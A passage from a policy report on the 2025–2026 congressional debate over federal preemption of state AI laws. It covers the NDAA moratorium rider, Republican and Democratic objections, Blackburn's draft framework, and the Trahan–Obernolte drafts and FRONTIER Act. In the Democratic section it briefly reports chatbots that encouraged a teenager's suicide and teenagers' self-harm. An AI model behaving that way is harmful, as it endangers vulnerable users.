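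In 2025 Scalise pushed for preemption although the responsible committees had not agreed to it. In 2026 the leaders of both chambers supported the chip bills but still waited for a committee chair. This is good evidence that Rogers was describing a real practice, not inventing an excuse. Negotiators also had nearly five months to work on published bills, and used some of that time to soften the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, while the softened version would require them to get American permission.

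Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's ranking member, had asked Democrats to vote down the whole NDAA over AI preemption, but she supports all three chip bills, so she is evidently not against riders in general. The two positions are consistent, because her letter had attacked both the moratorium itself and the way its backers were trying to pass it. Still, they show that members' views on what belongs in a defense bill depend a good deal on what the rider would do.

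Opponents of the chip controls have since taken up the procedural argument. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defense bill without the controls, which he thought would harm the American AI chip industry. His demand for a "clean" bill resembles Ross's objection and has the same difficulty with past practice. Rogers's test would not help him, because the committee leaders have agreed.

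*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 bill by mid-October. On December 4 the compromise text was still unpublished, though Bloomberg had reported that it could appear within days. Reports on the final talks were about chips, not state AI laws. But the 2025 proposal surfaced only in the last weeks of negotiation, so no one can confirm that the bill omits preemption until the text is published.

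## Why Republicans and Democrats defended state AI laws

An agreement among four committee leaders would have resolved Rogers's objection. Most of the other objectors opposed the policy itself. They thought Congress should not stop states from enforcing their AI laws, or at least not before passing its own rules.

### Hawley, Greene, Johnson and Blackburn

Josh Hawley of Missouri made the fullest Republican case on December 3, 2025, the day after Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the NDAA. He said on "Washington Watch," a Christian conservative program, that the provision would keep states from stopping deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images, often of real people) and from protecting children online. He argued that states had led on sexual deepfakes in schools, the tracking of children online and child trafficking, and that "this is mostly red states," according to The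 Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). He asked why Republicans would want to "cut their legs out from under them."

Republican states had passed laws of this kind. Texas bans developing an AI system in order to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, as Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Hawley also claimed that no state regulation that "touches AI" would survive, which is harder to check because the rider had no public text.

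He blamed technology companies for the campaign. He said they were "willing to spend any amount of money" to avoid restrictions and that he expected them to try again. Several of the largest companies did want preemption, but that doesn't show the case for common rules is wrong.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected on principle, writing that states must keep the right to make laws on "AI and anything else" for their own benefit and that "federalism must be preserved." Taken literally, her position is the most absolute of the four because it would rule out preemption even by a strict federal law.

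Ron Johnson of Wisconsin doubted that Congress could regulate AI well. He called AI an "enormously complex problem" and told Fox News that the country would be better off if Congress "passed a lot fewer laws," saying it had botched health care. He also worried that the people who understood AI best had a financial interest in the advice they gave. That concern is a reason to distrust a federal framework, but it does little to support state laws, since state legislators have to rely on many of the same experts.

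Like Johnson, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had reason to vote against a moratorium, but unlike him, she wanted Congress to legislate. She insisted that federal protections come before preemption, as she had argued in July after abandoning her deal with Cruz. In December her spokesperson told Fox News that she wanted a framework to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives."

### The Democratic case

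The letter that Doris Matsui and her colleagues sent to congressional leaders on November 26 lists 81 signatories (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). All were Democrats, and they made up more than a third of the party's House members. One of them, Eleanor Holmes Norton of the District of Columbia, was a delegate who could not vote on the House floor.

The lawmakers mainly argued that a moratorium would leave people with too little protection. They wrote that the federal government had not passed or even seriously discussed a comprehensive AI safety law, while states were dealing with deepfakes, scams, biased automated systems and dangers to children. They mentioned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide they said a chatbot had encouraged. They also objected to the executive order Trump was then preparing, so moving the policy out of the defense bill would not have satisfied them.

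Like Hawley, the signers pointed to laws from Republican states. Utah had required companies to disclose some uses of generative AI and then added rules for mental health chatbots. But the signers gave more space to California's SB 53, which they called "a common-sense framework." That law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

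They cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The survey is good evidence that Americans want rules, but weaker evidence that they want states to set them, because someone who wanted a single federal standard could have given the same answer.

The Congressional Progressive Caucus gave similar reasons for its formal vote against the rider. It cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. It said 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. The caucus also called state laws the "only recourse" consumers had against these harms. That overstates the case, because federal consumer protection and civil rights laws can also apply to AI.

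Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who signed the Matsui letter, had criticized the rider on November 18 at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on the risks and benefits of chatbots. Trahan said she could not reconcile the hearing with Republican leaders' attempt to ban state AI rules. "Let's just say in public what you are pushing in private," she told Republicans, according to Common Dreams (2025). She said that if the moratorium was under discussion in the speaker's office, the committee should discuss it too.

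Trahan also called the policy "unconstitutional," but Congress's power to override state law is well established, and she later wrote a bill that depends on it. A ban on state lawmaking that sets no federal rule raises harder constitutional questions than a federal rule that replaces state ones, but her argument about secrecy was stronger.

Frank Pallone, the committee's ranking member, said at the same hearing that Congress had "no reason" to stop states from regulating AI's harms when it had not passed a similar law itself. He was speaking generally, but his statement makes it likely that he, like Cantwell, would have withheld the agreement Rogers required.

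### Answers to the patchwork argument

Hawley conceded part of preemption supporters' complaint about fifty sets of rules. "I'm sure that there's some crazy regulation out there," he said, but "that's why we have federalism." On this view, a state is free to try a bad law, and other states can learn from the result without copying the law.

That works well for a law about deepfakes in schools, whose effects mostly stay within the state, but less well for rules on how companies build AI models. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere and can't cheaply train a different one for each state, so a strict rule in California may affect users in Missouri who had no vote on it. Trahan herself later made a version of this argument in a joint op-ed with Jay Obernolte, writing that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the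 Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The Matsui letter replied that supporters of preemption had the tradeoff "exactly backwards," because clear rules give people the confidence to use new technology. It noted that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta had praised it. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation stops innovation, but it doesn't really address the cost of complying with many different laws. And OpenAI had praised SB 53 as a path to "harmonization with the federal government," which is close to what supporters of a national standard wanted.

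Blackburn agreed with the moratorium's backers that the patchwork of state laws was a problem, saying in a December statement that it had "hindered AI innovation." She disagreed with them only about what should replace it.

### A ceiling or a minimum

Most of these objectors wanted some federal rules, but they disagreed about whether states could add stricter rules on the same subject. States may do so if federal law sets only a minimum, often called a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

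Blackburn would accept preemption in exchange for strong protections, and it turned out that Trahan would too. Cantwell has also left room for it. By September 2026 she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Pallone's wording at the hearing left the same possibility open, because he objected that Congress had not yet acted.

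The clearest demand for a national minimum came from outside Congress. J.B. Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wanted national protections "as a regulatory floor." Labor and civil liberties groups later opposed preemption even when it came with new federal duties. Among members of Congress, Greene's statement comes closest to this view, although she was defending states' powers and did not ask for federal rules. The Progressive Caucus had taken a position only on that year's defense bill.

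The parties also wanted different rules. The Matsui letter's signers worried about automated systems that "entrench bias," a concern behind the Colorado law that Trump attacked in his executive order. Blackburn wanted audits to detect bias against conservatives. Members who disagreed this much could still unite against a moratorium because leaving state laws alone, unlike writing a federal replacement, did not require them to choose between these aims.

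### Blackburn, Hawley and Greene in 2026

Sen. Marsha Blackburn outlined a federal bill on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order, according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She named it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and praised the president for seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty," although he had endorsed the rider a month earlier. On March 18, 2026, she released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages.

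The draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized AI copies and provide that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After two years, it would end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Technology companies would have strong reasons to oppose almost all of these provisions.

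The draft that Blackburn called "one federal rulebook" would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, but it has no single preemption clause covering all of them. Some of its titles have their own preemption clauses, and laws that apply generally would survive, according to the law firm Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. State child safety laws would give way only where they directly conflicted with the federal standard, so on child safety, the subject Blackburn cared about most, the draft works more like a minimum than a ceiling.

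She said Trump had asked her to "take a shot" at a draft as a starting point for discussion. The White House did not endorse the result. Its spokesperson referred only to "productive conversations with legislators," according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

Blackburn included several of Hawley's proposals. One would ban AI companion chatbots for children and make companies verify users' ages. Another would make public companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs every quarter. She also included a bill by Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that Hawley had co-sponsored. It would let people sue over harm from AI systems as they can over other defective products.

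Hawley had told Fox News in December that he agreed Congress should "create one standard," and that it could start by banning chatbots for minors. In September 2026 he was promoting a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of human control. He said the administration was already doing some of this informally and he wanted "a little more process around it." As Roll Call described them, these bills would add federal requirements without removing state ones, so his idea of one standard seems quite different from Scalise's.

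Some of the objectors have left Congress or may soon leave. Greene resigned from the House in January 2026. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee when she released her draft, and if she won she would have to give up a Senate seat she could otherwise hold until 2031. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker who signed the Matsui letter, had already announced that she would retire at the end of her term. Hawley's term lasts until 2031 and Johnson's until 2029.

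### Trahan's draft with Obernolte

On June 4, 2026, less than seven months after she attacked the rider, Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April that is unusually good at hacking.

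The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). It would also replace state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

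According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so that similar duties would apply nationally and state attorneys general could help enforce them. It would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. States could still regulate how people use AI after its release, and laws on civil rights, consumer privacy and other general subjects would survive.

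Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. SB 53, which Trahan and her colleagues had praised in November, would lose its force either way. Her proposal isn't quite a reversal, because they had objected to blocking states without a "meaningful federal alternative," and she could argue that she was now offering one. They had also noted that SB 53 could be aligned with a future federal framework.

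Bullock thought the preemption would reach much further than Trahan's examples. He argued that a court would probably ask whether a state law effectively regulated development, whatever the law was called. Otherwise a state could get around the ban by forbidding the sale of any model not trained in a certain way. Under that test, the draft would almost certainly displace parts of the Texas law against AI made to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace chatbot safety laws like Idaho's, if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock considered the federal part of the bill the best framework anyone had proposed. But he thought the bill as written would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block state laws not yet passed.

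If he is right, the draft threatened some of the laws Hawley had defended. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Both could be partly right, since the draft protected laws about how AI is used but not necessarily laws about how it is trained.

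Democrats split over the draft on the day it appeared. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, refused to support it because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Trahan, Lieu and Foushee had signed the Matsui letter, but the other two Democrats who helped Trahan release the draft, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had not.

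Lieu later said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders. He shared Trahan's sense of urgency but thought she had acted without enough agreement, and he promised a separate Democratic framework by the end of the year. The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups also objected to the draft. Scalise still wanted preemption but said he would look to Guthrie's committee for a bill, not to Obernolte.

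### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with the same four co-sponsors. Peters said criticism of the June draft had produced a better bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The bill would preempt state requirements that AI developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of those risks, and report safety incidents. It expressly protects state laws on harm to minors from the use of AI, which addresses much of the worry about chatbot laws. The main targets are the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

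The July text drops the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, though Roll Call was still describing the limit in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the changes but objected that the preemption would be permanent and would begin at once, before the new system of private auditors was ready. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that loose drafting could extend the clause to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers.

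The bill's deadlines support the complaint about timing. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). If SB 53 lost its force immediately, Californians could spend that year without either the state requirement or the federal one. This would be a smaller version of the gap Trahan condemned in November. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations," so a court might decide that it doesn't affect existing laws. That would close the gap but defeat the clause's stated purpose. Delaying the preemption until the federal duties began would be simpler.

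The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced, and neither had acted on it by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan said that month that the bill should "just be the start." Jeffries cited her work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI but did not endorse the bill. Lieu was promoting a different bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models.
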